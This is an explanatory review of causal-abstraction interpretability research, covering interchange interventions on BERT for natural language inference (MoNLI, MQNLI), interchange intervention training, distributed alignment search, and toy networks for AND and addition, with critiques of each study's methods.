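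The small share of examples may understate how far BERT agrees with INFER, according to Geiger and colleagues. They ran the full set of swaps at only one of 36 locations, because covering them all would have taken almost 300 million swaps. A larger clique could exist at one of the other 35. Their greedy search may also have missed larger cliques at the location they examined.

BERT might also store lexrel in different locations for different inputs. The group assumed a single location for all examples, so a swap between two examples that store the relation in different locations would fail even if BERT used the relation correctly in both. This possibility is hard to test fairly, because researchers who can choose a separate location for every example have far more ways to find agreement by chance. They would need an independent reason for each choice.

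Finally, swapping a whole vector may replace too much. Perhaps only some of the 768 numbers in the vector above *dogs* encode the relation, while others identify the word or carry information from the rest of the sentence. Replacing all of them can disturb the base run in ways unrelated to lexrel. Geiger and colleagues suggested experiments on individual units of the vector, and a 2023 re-analysis searched for combinations of units.

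## Does BERT follow the structure of sentences with several quantifiers?

INFER needs only one intermediate variable, because one pair of words decides each MoNLI label. Longer sentences take more steps. To judge whether "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread", a reader must combine the effects of four quantifiers and an adjective. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues tested whether BERT does this phrase by phrase, as a tree-shaped algorithm would.

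Their test sentences came from MQNLI (Multiply Quantified Natural Language Inference), a dataset that Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, generated from a template. Every sentence has nine slots in this order:

quantifier, adjective, noun, negation, adverb, verb, quantifier, adjective, noun

The sentence "Not every sad baker fairly admits not every odd idea" fills every slot in the template except negation. The quantifiers are "every", "not every", "some" and "no", the negation is "does not", and each of the other slots has 100 possible words. Adjectives, adverbs and negation are optional, and a placeholder token marks each empty slot so that matching words always have matching positions in the premise and hypothesis. The template allows more than 10^26 pairs of sentences.

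The vocabulary is deliberately easy. Two different words in the same slot count as unrelated, so the task doesn't require knowing that bakers are people. All the difficulty comes from the quantifiers, negation and modifiers. Without further balancing, about 98% of the pairs would be neutral, so the group sampled them so that each of the three labels makes up a third of the data.

Geiger and colleagues point out that one shortcut remains. The two sentences together always contain an even number of negations ("no", "not every" and "does not") for an entailment and an odd number for a contradiction. A program that only counted negations and never answered "neutral" would therefore score about 67%.

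### From word relations to a sentence relation

The algorithm comes from natural logic, which reasons directly about phrases instead of translating them into formulas. A phrase in the premise stands in one of seven relations to its counterpart in the hypothesis:

- Equivalence: *couch* and *sofa*.
- Entailment: *crow* and *bird*.
- Reverse entailment: *bird* and *crow*.
- Negation: *human* and *nonhuman*, which share nothing and together cover everything.
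- Alternation: *cat* and *dog*, which share nothing but leave other things out.
- Cover: *animal* and *nonhuman*, which overlap and together cover everything.
- Independence: *hungry* and *hippo*, which fit none of the other relations.

The tree runs from pairs of words up to the two sentences. At each node, a rule takes the relations between smaller phrases and any operators applied to them (such as "every" in the premise and "some" in the hypothesis), and returns the relation between the larger phrases. The table gives a worked example from the 2019 paper.

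| Part of the sentence | Premise | Hypothesis | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object noun phrase | rock | large rock | Reverse entailment |
| Adverb and verb | happily kicks | kicks | Entailment |
| Verb phrase with object | happily kicks every rock | kicks some large rock | Entailment |
| The same with negation | happily kicks every rock | does not kick some large rock | Alternation |
| Subject noun phrase | tall kid | tall kid | Equivalence |
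| Whole sentence | every tall kid happily kicks every rock | no tall kid does not kick some large rock | Entailment |

The third row holds because anyone who kicks every rock also kicks the large ones, given MQNLI's assumption that there are some. In the fourth row, "does not kick some large rock" means "kicks no large rock" in MQNLI. Nobody can both kick every rock and kick no large rock, but someone who kicks only one large rock does neither, so the relation is alternation. If every tall kid does the first, no tall kid does the second, so the premise entails the hypothesis.

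### A hard but fair test

Geiger and colleagues wanted a difficult test that could still be solved using the training data. They illustrate the idea with sentences of the form "p implies q", in which "not" may precede q. There are eight cases, since p and q can each be true or false and "not" can be present or absent. Four well-chosen cases are enough to learn the other four. The four must include every combination of truth values on the two sides of "implies", and both truth values of q with and without "not". The learner also needs to know the truth value of "not q" in each case, or it can't separate the effect of "not" from that of "implies".

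The group calls a split between training and test data fair if a simple learner can solve the test perfectly by memorising what each node of the tree returns for each combination of inputs. The training data in the hardest MQNLI split contain only the minimum this learner needs. The split is fair only if the training data also give the correct relation at every node, so the group trained its networks on labelled pairs of sub-phrases as well as whole sentences.

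| Network | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 46.3 |
| CBOW | 54.0 |
| Tree network, simpler version | 80.2 |
| BERT | 88.5 |
| Tree network, stronger version | 90.3 |

The two tree networks have the natural logic tree built into their architecture and combine the premise and hypothesis at every node. The 2021 paper compares BERT only with the simpler one, which it treats as an idealised upper bound. The stronger one combines vectors in a more elaborate way and averaged 90.3% over five runs in 2019, slightly better than BERT. BERT's result is the best for a general-purpose network.

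The BiLSTM scored 99.4% on its training data but 46.3% on its test data, so it failed to generalise. A BERT without pre-training reached about 49.1%. Apart from the pre-trained BERT, every general-purpose network in the two studies scored below the 67% that a model could get by counting negative expressions. To score 88.5%, the pre-trained BERT must also have recognised many of the neutral pairs.

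### Testing one node at a time

Geiger and colleagues tested the tree one node at a time. For each node, they wrote a reduced algorithm that computes the relation at that node as its only intermediate variable, then computes the label. They looked for each variable in BERT's vectors above the relevant words and above the CLS and SEP tokens.

If the base is the pair about kicking rocks and the source's objects are unrelated, such as *bread* in the premise and *chair* in the hypothesis, the algorithm replaces the base's reverse entailment with independence. Its answer changes from "entailment" to "neutral", since kids who kick every object of one kind need not kick any of an unrelated kind. If the source's objects are *large rock* and *rock* instead, the answer remains "entailment", because anyone who kicks every large rock kicks some rock. Object noun phrases in MQNLI have four possible relations,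 and only independence changes the answer for this base.

For each network, the group sampled 1,000 examples that the network labelled correctly and ran interchange interventions on all 1 million ordered pairs at every candidate location. They then looked for the largest clique with at least one impactful pair. The table gives the size of the largest clique found for each variable, as a percentage of the 1,000 examples.

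| Relation between the two sentences' | BiLSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Subject quantifiers | 0.7 | 13.1 |
| Subject adjectives | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| Subject nouns | 1.2 | 5.5 |
| Subject noun phrases | 1.0 | 6.7 |
| Negations | 0.7 | 21.4 |
| Adverbs | 1.4 | 7.9 |
| Verbs | 0.4 | 11.4 |
| Adverb–verb phrases | 0.4 | 11.4 |
| Object quantifiers | 0.9 | 7.3 |
| Object adjectives | 0.9 | 14.1 |
| Object nouns | 0.7 | 8.8 |
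| Object noun phrases | 0.7 | 38.3 |
| Predicates, including any negation | 0.9 | 11.8 |

BERT's clique is larger for every variable, and the one for object noun phrases is especially large, with 383 examples. All 146,306 swaps between different examples in that clique succeeded. The best location was the fourth-layer vector above the premise's object adjective. In a sentence without such an adjective, like the one about kicking every rock, the vector is above a placeholder token. By the fourth layer, several rounds of processing could have added information from the nouns and adjectives of both sentences to that vector.

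The 38.3% figure is easy to overrate, because a clique needs only one impactful pair to count. The variable has four possible values, so at least 250 of the 1,000 examples must share a value, and even a location with no effect would pass every swap among those examples. The number of impactful pairs among the clique's 73,153 would be better evidence than the clique's size. Still, the BiLSTM's cliques never exceeded 2.5% under the same rules, so easy pairs, such as those that share a value, evidently don't produce a large qualifying clique in every network.

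The group also tried 22 alternative algorithms for the same location, each with an intermediate variable that depends on a slightly different set of words. Leaving out both object adjectives reduced the clique to 8.8%, while leaving out only the premise's object noun reduced it to 33.8%. Adding the premise's subject noun gave 37.2%, 11 examples short of the original. No alternative did better, which supports the natural logic variable, and the large drop without the adjectives shows that the location isn't equally compatible with every algorithm. But differences as small as 11 examples, in one trained BERT and one sample, are weak evidence of exactly which words the variable combines.

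These results don't establish that BERT follows the tree. Each clique concerns one variable, and different cliques may contain different examples, so the experiments don't show that BERT uses the relation between object noun phrases to compute the relation between the larger verb phrases, as the algorithm does. Researchers could test this by swapping the noun phrase relation and checking whether the state at the verb phrase's location changes as predicted.

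### What probes and integrated gradients add

The group also trained probes on 12,800 examples to read each relation from BERT's vectors. For object noun phrases, the probes succeeded at nearly all locations, but swaps worked well at only a few. Subtracting the accuracy of control probes did not qualitatively change the results.

This correction had the opposite problem for quantifiers and negation, because there are so few pairs of these words that a control probe can memorise a random label for each pair. The control probe then matches the real probe's accuracy, so selectivity falls to nearly zero even where the relation is easy to read. The probes were therefore little help in choosing between locations for either kind of variable.

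Integrated gradients is a method for estimating how much each part of an input contributes to a network's output F. It compares the input x with a baseline b and assigns the i-th number in x the score

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα.

The integral averages the output's sensitivity to that number as the input moves in a straight line from b to x. The score measures an effect on the output, which a probe's accuracy does not. Geiger and colleagues computed the score for sentence pairs that differ in exactly one position, such as an adjective. As they expected, BERT's first-layer vectors at that position generally had higher scores than those at a randomly chosen position where the sentences match.

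This confirms that the differing words matter, but a score doesn't show whether a vector holds the relation between two noun phrases or just a single adjective. The swaps show which it holds, because the two possibilities lead to different predicted labels.

### What BERT had already learned from sub-phrases

The sub-phrase training makes it harder to claim that BERT learned the structure of the sentences by itself. For each full example, the group added 11 smaller ones, each a matching pair of phrases labeled with the relation that natural logic assigns to it. For example, the pair *rock* and *large rock* would be labeled "reverse entailment". The same relations later served as the intermediate variables in the swaps.

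Without the sub-phrases, BERT's test accuracy fell from 88.5% to 54.5%. The successful network had therefore been taught to compute the relations, rather than discovering them from sentences labelled only "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". The drop doesn't show that BERT can't find the relations for itself, because full-sentence labels alone don't determine all the rules, which makes the hardest split unfair without the sub-phrases.

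Training BERT on the relations between sub-phrases did not guarantee that it would use them in longer sentences. The sub-phrases had their own set of labels, separate from the three for sentences, and nothing in the training required BERT to compute one from the other or to store a relation in a particular vector. The large rise in sentence accuracy suggests that BERT applied what it learned from the phrases to full sentences. The swaps also show that, for many examples, one vector affects the sentence label much as the relation between object noun phrases should.

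The format of the sub-phrases may have encouraged this. Each phrase kept its position from the full sentence, and a mask hid everything else. To label *rock* and *large rock*, BERT had to combine information from only the object positions and send the result to the CLS column. It could then use the same route when the rest of the sentence was visible. For the BiLSTM, the group moved the phrases to the start of the input, so they no longer had the same positions as in the full sentence.

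The BiLSTM was also trained on sub-phrase labels, and its tiny cliques show that such labels don't guarantee successful swaps. But it is an imperfect control because it lacked pre-training, had a different architecture and failed the sentence task. A better comparison would repeat the swaps on the BERT trained without sub-phrases. If the large clique disappeared, that would suggest the sub-phrases had produced the structure. If it remained, BERT would have formed something like the noun phrase variable from sentence labels, even without learning enough of the other rules to pass the test.

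Existing evidence makes it reasonable to say that BERT "learned the structure" of at least some sentences, if this means that it learned to reuse a relation it had been trained on with phrases. The evidence doesn't justify saying that BERT inferred the natural logic tree from sentence labels.

### Training a network to pass the swaps

The group's next method made the teaching explicit. Interchange intervention training uses the algorithm's answer after a swap as the correct answer for the network. Each training step has three parts:

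1. Perform the swap in the algorithm and record its answer.
2. Perform the matching swap in the network and measure how far its output is from that answer.
3. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the difference.

The inserted state comes from the source run, so the adjustment passes back through both runs. Weights that come before the location receive one update from the base and another from the source. If A(b, s) is the algorithm's answer after a swap with base b and source s, and N(b, s) is the network's output, the training minimises

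Σ Loss(A(b, s), N(b, s)),

summed over pairs of inputs. Geiger and colleagues prove that if this total reaches zero over all pairs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network for that variable. The loss doesn't have to reach zero, though. It was still positive when their AND network passed every swap, because the network's scores were on the right side of the threshold without being perfect.

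They compared the method with two others that use the same algorithm. Multi-task training adds a small classifier that reads the variable from the chosen location, and trains the whole network to make this easier. Data augmentation recombines parts of the inputs themselves and uses the algorithm to label the new examples.

An image task shows how the methods differ. A network receives four handwritten digits in a square, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The training data leave out certain digits in certain corners, and the test includes those combinations. The variables are the digits in the four corners.

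| Training method | Test accuracy (%) | Test IIA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 20.6 |
| Multi-task | 0.0 | 20.5 |
| Data augmentation | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Swaps | 93.9 | 94.9 |
| Swaps and multi-task | 96.0 | 96.6 |
| Swaps within the same corner only | 0.1 | 16.9 |

Multi-task training alone made no difference, since a variable can be easy to read from a location without the network using it correctly. The last row shows that much of the success came from swaps between corners, which put the internal state for a digit into a corner where that digit never appeared in the training images. Data augmentation did something similar with the images and worked nearly as well.

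Swap training helped less when the pattern missing from training was harder to supply. In another task, a network had to turn commands into moves on a grid. Swap training raised accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of size and shape from 41.7% to 65.7%, but for targets in a direction absent from training, accuracy rose only from 0% to 0.3%. Adding multi-task training raised accuracy on those targets to 14.7%.

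For MQNLI, the group chose the relation between the two verb phrases, including their objects. In the kicking example, "happily kicks every rock" entails "kicks some large rock". (The paper sometimes calls this dataset "MoNLI" by mistake.) They assigned the relation to the vector above the premise's verb and tried six layers. This time they left out the labelled sub-phrases, and the algorithm supplied the verb phrase relation only for the swaps and the multi-task classifier. They trained on a million pairs of examples and tried to make half of them impactful.

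Geiger and colleagues report that accuracy and IIA were both close to 100% when the variable was at layer 6 or later. The best networks were trained with both the swaps and multi-task training. Accuracy was lower at earlier layers, probably because BERT needs several layers to combine the verb, adverb, quantifier and noun phrase from each sentence.

Data augmentation also produced perfect accuracy. The researchers replaced the verb phrases in one example with those from another, which gave BERT the combinations held out in the hardest split. But IIA was very low at the chosen location. As with the AND network, BERT could answer correctly without having the proposed intermediate variable where the researchers looked for it.

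The comparison on IIA favours swap training, because this training optimises something close to IIA at a location the researchers chose in advance. The augmented BERT could compute the same relation elsewhere, or spread it over several vectors, and still score badly. The near-perfect IIA shows that BERT can keep this relation in one vector and use it to label the sentences correctly. Testing whether BERT does so after ordinary training requires swaps on a network that was not trained on them.

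## How were the locations of variables found?

Researchers have to find a variable's location after ordinary training, but interchange intervention training lets them choose it in advance. In the MoNLI and MQNLI studies, researchers searched by trial and error. They proposed a location, ran swaps there, and compared the results with those from other locations. In 2023, distributed alignment search (DAS) replaced part of this trial and error with gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment also used to train a network's weights.

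### Sampling 36 vectors for MoNLI

In principle, an alignment could assign a different vector to each example. Even with only 36 vectors to choose from, the 2,678 MoNLI examples would then allow 36^2678 alignments, a number with more than 4,000 digits. Geiger and colleagues therefore assumed that one location serves every example. That left one alignment for each of the 36 vectors. The group couldn't afford to run every swap at all of them, so it searched in two stages:

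1. At each of the 36 locations, run swaps on randomly chosen pairs of examples. This gives 36 incomplete graphs.
2. Keep the location whose graph shows the most clustering, and run the full set of swaps there.

The location chosen was the layer-3 vector above the substituted word in the hypothesis. The paper does not report how many swaps were made in the first stage or define clustering.

The definition of clustering matters because, on the most obvious reading, a different location should have been chosen. Swapping the CLS vector at layer 12 makes BERT give the source input's answer, and swapping either of the other two vectors there has no effect. If BERT labels most of MoNLI correctly, all three locations produce clusters of more than a thousand examples, while the largest clique at layer 3 has 98. The group may have measured clustering in a way that discounts such cases, or set these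 locations aside. Either would be sensible, but readers can't tell why layer 3 was chosen or how close the other candidates came.

### A week of computing for MQNLI

The MQNLI study had more variables to locate, so Geiger and colleagues gave each one a short list of columns to search. For a relation between single words, such as the two object adjectives, they searched the columns above those two words. For a relation between noun phrases, they searched the columns above all four adjectives and nouns. In BERT, they also tried the CLS and SEP columns for every variable.

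They left out the final layer, where only the CLS vector can affect the answer. (A figure caption gives the opposite reason, evidently by mistake.) That left 11 layers, so the relation between object noun phrases had at least 66 candidate vectors. Each vector was tested with a million ordered pairs, so this variable alone required at least 66 million swaps.

The full search covered 14 variables at 11 layers, or 154 experiments. Each took 1.15 hours on average, for a total of about 177 GPU hours, or roughly a week on a single graphics card. Running time grows with the square of the number of examples, so using all 10,000 test examples instead of a sample of 1,000 would have taken about two years on the same card.

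The short lists of locations were reasonable guesses, but they could miss the right one. For the relation between verb phrases with their objects, the group looked above CLS, SEP and the two object quantifiers, but not above the verbs. A few months later, the group used swap training to put this relation above the premise's verb, and BERT could then use it there almost perfectly. The 2021 search could not show whether BERT would store the relation there without that training.

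### What the searches assumed

Like the MoNLI search, the MQNLI search was limited to using one location for all inputs and replacing whole vectors. Neither search replaced vectors in two columns at once, so both relied on the assumption that BERT stores a variable above a single token.

A network could easily store a variable in more than one place. In the MoNLI study, probes could read the word relation from the representations above both substituted words. If BERT keeps a copy in each place and later layers use both, swapping only one copy gives those layers contradictory values. The swap may then fail even though BERT uses the relation just as the algorithm does.

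Without this assumption, there are many more candidates to test. An MQNLI input has about 27 tokens, so testing every single vector below the final layer would mean 297 candidates, several times more than the group tried but still manageable. There are almost 44,000 pairs of vectors, and the number of sets of any size has 90 digits.

### Choosing the winner and reporting its score

Both studies chose a location because it scored well, then reported its score on the same examples. Such scores tend to be too high, because the best of many candidates usually scores well partly by luck.

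Suppose 66 locations all had a true success rate of 50%, and we estimated each from 1,000 independent tests. The estimates would typically be off by about 1.6 percentage points, and the highest of the 66 would be around 54%. With a million independent tests, the highest would be only about 50.1%. The MQNLI study had a million swaps per location, but they all reused the same 1,000 examples, so they gave only as much information as far fewer independent tests.

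Luck on this scale can't explain the main result, the wide gap between BERT's cliques and the BiLSTM's. BERT had more chances to get lucky, because the BiLSTMs tested had only two, four or six layers, but the extra chances weren't nearly enough to account for the gap.

The choice of location is more likely to change the outcome of a close comparison. The MQNLI study tested the 22 alternative algorithms only at the location that had scored best in the search for the original variable. Any of them might have done better elsewhere, so some of the original's 11-example lead may come from the choice of location.

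In the MoNLI study, the choice of location probably biased the results less, because most of the swaps in the second stage were new and could have contradicted the results of the first. The choice of clique matters more than the choice of location, because the greedy search picks examples whose swaps succeeded.

A fresh sample would have solved much of the problem for MQNLI. The template can easily generate another 1,000 examples, and because each of the 14 variables already has one fixed location, repeating the test for all of them would take only 14 million swaps.

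### A variable that no neuron holds

A search can also fail because it looks at the wrong kind of location. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, demonstrate this with a network for the logical operation AND. Counting true as 1 and false as 0, its two hidden neurons are

- first neuron = 0.94p − 0.34q
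- second neuron = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network answers "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. It is right on all four inputs:

| Input (p, q) | First neuron | Second neuron | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | False |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | False |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |

The proposed algorithm again stores p and q separately and checks that both are true. The natural alignment matches p to the first neuron and q to the second. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping p gives the algorithm p = 1 and q = 1, so it returns "true". In the network, the same swap sets the first neuron to 0.60 and leaves the second at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, and the network returns "false".

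Swapping q from (0, 1) into (1, 1) fails in the same way. The other 30 of the 32 possible swaps succeed, so the IIA is 93.75%. Matching either variable to the other neuron, to both neurons or to neither gives a lower score. A researcher who tried every set of neurons would conclude that the algorithm describes this network only approximately.

That conclusion would be wrong. If we plot the two neurons' values as a point on a sheet of paper, changing p moves the point along a line tilted 20 degrees from the first axis, and changing q moves it at right angles to that line. (The 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees.) The network keeps p and q completely separate, but along directions that don't line up with its neurons. Turning the axes by 20 degrees gives new coordinates:

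- y₁ = 0.94 × first neuron + 0.34 × second neuron = p
- y₂ = −0.34 × first neuron + 0.94 × second neuron = q

The swap that failed earlier works in these coordinates. The base (0, 1) has y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 1, and the source supplies y₁ = 1. Rotating back to the original axes gives neuron values of 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, so the network outputs "true". With the weights unchanged, every swap in the new coordinates produces a state that the network also reaches on some ordinary input, and all 32 results match the algorithm.

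A rotation keeps right angles intact. In the earlier AND network, with neurons 0.45p + 0.05q and 0.05p + 0.5q, the directions for p and q are not quite perpendicular, so no rotation makes every swap succeed, but a transformation that also stretches or skews the axes would. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't need a rotation in principle, though they use one throughout.

### How DAS learns the rotation

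We can work out the right rotation from the weights in the 20-degree network, but we don't know it in advance in a trained network with hundreds of dimensions, so distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it from interchange interventions.

Let h_b and h_s be the vectors at the chosen location in the base and source runs. R is the rotation matrix, I is the identity matrix, and P is a matrix that keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero. DAS puts this vector into the base run:

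h_new = R⁻¹[(I − P)R h_b + P R h_s]

The intervention rotates the source and base vectors with R, takes k coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates the result back. The rest of the network then computes as usual. If R leaves the axes unchanged, this is an ordinary swap of k neurons. If k is the full length of the vector, the intervention swaps the whole vector, as in the earlier studies.

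The search for R goes as follows:

1. Choose a layer, a token and a value of k, and start with an arbitrary rotation.
2. Perform the swap for a batch of base and source inputs, and measure how far the network's outputs are from the algorithm's answers.
3. Adjust R slightly to reduce the difference, and repeat with new batches.

DAS uses essentially the same measure of the difference as interchange intervention training. That method changes the network until it fits the algorithm, whereas DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and changes only the coordinates in which researchers examine it. For an algorithm with two variables, DAS reserves a separate block of coordinates for each. Its training data include swaps of one variable and swaps of both at once, with each variable's value taken from a different source.

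DAS removes the need to replace whole vectors, but the other two assumptions remain. One rotation has to work for every input, and in BERT, Geiger and colleagues searched only the CLS column. Searching several tokens together would have made the rotation matrix R too large. R has about 590,000 entries for one vector of 768 numbers, but would have about 236 million for 20 tokens. They chose CLS because the classifier uses that column to produce its answer, and they tested layers 7, 9 and 11. They did not return to the layer-3 vector above the hypothesis's word, so their results don't directly confirm or overturn the 2020 finding at that location.

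The main tables also report only the best of three runs, scored on the training data even though the group made separate test sets. This can inflate the scores of a method this flexible, since a rotation in 768 dimensions has about 295,000 independent parameters and the largest training set for MoNLI had 24,000 examples.

A later replication, *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, used the published settings for BERT at layer 9, where the original paper reports an IIA of 1.00, and obtained 0.87, 0.89 and 0.95 from three random starting points. All three are high, but reporting only the best would hide the eight-point spread. The replication attributes the remaining gap from 1.00 to small differences in data sampling or tokenization.

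### The brute-force comparison

Geiger and colleagues also searched over ordinary neurons to see whether the rotation was worth learning. They tried blocks of k neighbouring neurons, called sliding windows, and kept the block with the highest IIA. In the small network trained to compare two pairs of objects, the window moved along the layer from the first neuron. In BERT, they tried only five starting points among the 768 positions of the CLS vector: 0, 64, 128, 256 and 512.

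This is a weak version of brute force because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason for the ones that store a variable to be next to each other. The group didn't try every combination because, by the paper's estimates, it would have taken too long to run.

| Task | Sliding windows | DAS | Every combination (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing pairs | 31 seconds for 32 alignments | 502 seconds | 6 × 10⁸ seconds |
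| MoNLI | 198 seconds for 5 alignments | 1,105 seconds | 2 × 10⁵⁸ seconds |

There are about 601 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32. At roughly one second each, testing them all would take 19 years. The estimate for MoNLI assumes sets of 32 neurons, but the DAS experiments on BERT used at least 64 dimensions per variable, which allows far more combinations. DAS was slower than testing the few windows the group tried, but its running time doesn't grow with the number of possible alignments.

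The window scores themselves have a problem. The group tested three algorithms on each task, at three layers each. One has two variables, which are the relations within the two pairs or, for MoNLI, negation and the word relation. Another has just one of those relations, and the third stores the identity of a single object or word. The preprint gives these scores for the best window:

| Algorithm | Comparing pairs, layers 1, 2, 3 | MoNLI, layers 7, 9, 11 |
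|---|---|---|
| Two variables | 0.60, 0.56, 0.52 | 0.60, 0.56, 0.52 |
| One relation | 0.64, 0.64, 0.57 | 0.64, 0.64, 0.57 |
| Identity of one object or word | 0.50, 0.51, 0.54 | 0.50, 0.51, 0.54 |

All nine pairs of figures are identical, although they are supposed to come from different networks, tasks and layers. If each score could plausibly take ten values, the chance of all nine matching would be about one in a billion. Someone almost certainly copied one row of results into the other table.

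The scores more likely belong to the task of comparing pairs. The paper's discussion of that task quotes the 0.60, and the two-variable scores fall from layer to layer, as the DAS scores for that task do, whereas on MoNLI DAS does much better at layer 9 than at layer 7. The appendix also describes the BERT search as covering all layers, which doesn't fit separate scores for three of them. This evidence isn't conclusive. One score looks odd even for comparing pairs. At layer 3, the best window reaches 0.57 for the algorithm with one relation, but DAS reaches only 0.50. Any window is one of the rotations that DAS could have learned, so if the 0.57 is correct, gradient descent missed a better alignment.

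Without reliable window scores, the comparison for BERT depends on a second baseline, the "localist" alignment closest to the learned rotation. To build it, the group found the largest entry in the rotation matrix, matched its coordinate to its neuron, removed both, and repeated this until every coordinate had its own neuron. This alignment scored between 0.47 and 0.51 on MoNLI, about what a location with no effect would score. But if the learned rotation mixes hundreds of neurons in similar proportions, the largest entry is barely larger than the rest, and the choice of "closest" neurons is nearly arbitrary. The low scores show that one particular set of neurons doesn't work, but they are much weaker evidence that no set would.

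The evidence that the rotation helps is better for the small network. For the algorithm with two variables, the closest localist alignment reached 0.73, while DAS reached 1.00 in the best case.

### The search since 2023

With DAS, researchers still had to choose the number of dimensions by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* introduced Boundless DAS, which learns that number along with the rotation, and applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Stanford's *Scaling interpretability with LLMs*, a page about the same project, notes that earlier searches often relied on a network fine-tuned for one task and on inputs with a fixed length and template. In MQNLI, for example, "the vector above the premise's object adjective" refers to the same column in every input only because the template keeps a slot for that adjective, even when the slot is empty. In ordinary text, researchers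 first have to decide which tokens in two different sentences correspond.

Recent work mostly still uses a learned rotation but changes what it connects. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) learns a rotation for each of several networks, so that researchers can insert part of one network's state into another. Doan and colleagues (2026) also swapped a learned part of a vector. Other researchers look for variables among the features found by sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a vector as a combination of a few items from a long list. Sparse autoencoders are trained without any proposed algorithm, so their features can't be tailored to one as a DAS rotation can, but those features may not include the variable a researcher is looking for.

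## Do networks that add numbers form partial sums?

The three-number addition network in the 2021 paper is a hypothetical example that Geiger and colleagues use to explain the method before they turn to BERT. The Stanford AI Lab's overview presents its own version as "a simple illustrative example". Nobody trained either network and then worked out how it added, so neither is evidence that trained networks add two numbers and then a third.

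An invented network is still useful because we know exactly how it works and can check what we could learn from each kind of evidence. The results of later tests on trained networks are much less clear.

### A network built to match the algorithm

Suppose a network has two hidden neurons and these rules:

- H1 = x + y
- H2 = z
- output = H1 + H2

We match the algorithm's partial sum S1 to H1 and its copy of the third number, w, to H2. If we replace H1 with its value from a source (x′, y′, z′), the output becomes x′ + y′ + z, matching the algorithm's output. Replacing H2 gives x + y + z′, which also matches, as does the output when we replace both from two different sources. The network and the algorithm must agree after every swap, because each neuron always has the same value as its variable and both compute the output by the same rule. We therefore don't need to run the swaps to check.

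The appendix of the 2021 paper gives a formal version of this argument for a network with a third hidden neuron that has no effect on the output. The proof mistakenly matches the algorithm's final sum to that neuron instead of to the output, but the idea behind it still holds.

### A partial sum that the network ignores

The paper's case against probes uses three hidden neurons:

- H1 = x + y
- H2 = x + y + z
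- H3 = z
- output = H2

A probe on H1 recovers x + y perfectly because H1's value is x + y. But the output depends only on H2. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, swapping H1 changes its value from 3 to 9 but leaves the output at 6, whereas the algorithm would output 12.

The network and the algorithm agree on such a swap only if x + y is the same in the base and the source, which happens 6.7% of the time for random digits. Swapping H2 instead copies the source's whole answer, which is right only when the two inputs have the same third number, or 10% of the time. A probe can therefore score perfectly even when the network and the algorithm rarely agree after a swap.

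The Stanford AI Lab's overview recommends probes, and methods that score each neuron's contribution to the output, only to shortlist locations to test. Together they would work well here because H1 and H3 contribute nothing to the output, so a contribution score would rule them out however well a probe could read them.

Contribution scores also have limits, as Geiger and colleagues show with a network that adds four numbers. One neuron adds the first two, another adds the last two, and the output adds the results. For the input (3, 4, 5, 2), both neurons have the value 7, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives each a score of 7. Those scores are correct, since each neuron supplies half of the total of 14, but they don't show which inputs each neuron combines. Swapping in a neuron's value from another input does show this. Replacing the first neuron's value with the one it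 has for (1, 1, 5, 2) changes the output to 9, while doing the same for the second neuron leaves it at 14.

### A network that passes without forming the sum

A harder case for interchange interventions, constructed here and not taken from the published papers, is a network that copies its inputs and does nothing else until the output:

- H1 = x
- H2 = y
- H3 = z
- output = H1 + H2 + H3

A location can be a set of neurons, so we may match S1 to H1 and H2 together, and w to H3. The table shows what happens with (1, 3, 5) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source.

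| Neurons swapped | Hidden values after the swap | Output | Variable that predicts this output |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 and H2 | 4, 5, 5 | 14 | x + y |
| H2 and H3 | 1, 5, 6 | 12 | y + z |
| H1 and H3 | 4, 3, 6 | 13 | x + z |
| H1 only | 4, 3, 5 | 12 | x |

Every swap of H1 and H2 gives x′ + y′ + z, so the algorithm that adds x and y first is a causal abstraction of this network, with an IIA of 100%. The same is true of the algorithms that add y and z first or x and z first. But the network forms no partial sum before the output, so it uses none of these algorithms.

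The definition allows this because it includes a function that translates the state at a location into a value of the variable. Here the state is the pair (4, 5), and the function adds the two numbers to get the value 9. Perfect agreement shows that the rest of the network responds to x and y at that location only through their sum, but not that the network has already added them.

Limiting the swap to one dimension, as DAS can, doesn't solve the problem. We could describe H1 and H2 by their sum and difference, and take only the sum from the source. In the example, this changes the two neurons from 1 and 3 to 3.5 and 5.5, and the output is again 14.

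A better check is to swap x alone at the same location. This works in the copying network, where replacing H1 gives x′ + y + z. In the network built to match the algorithm, H1 holds only the total, so no part of it could supply a new x while keeping the old y. The best sign of a partial sum is therefore a location where swapping x + y succeeds but swapping x or y alone fails. Even then, the separate swaps might fail only because the researchers didn't find the right part of the state.

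### GPT-2 fine-tuned to add three numbers

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, until it could add any three numbers x, y and z from 1 to 10 without error. They then tested seven algorithms, each with one intermediate variable: x, y, z, x + y, y + z, x + z or the whole sum.

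At each layer, they used DAS to look for each variable in the vectors above all six prompt tokens at once. This was practical because they learned only the directions to swap, at most 256, instead of a full rotation matrix. Results were similar with 64, 128 and 256 directions.

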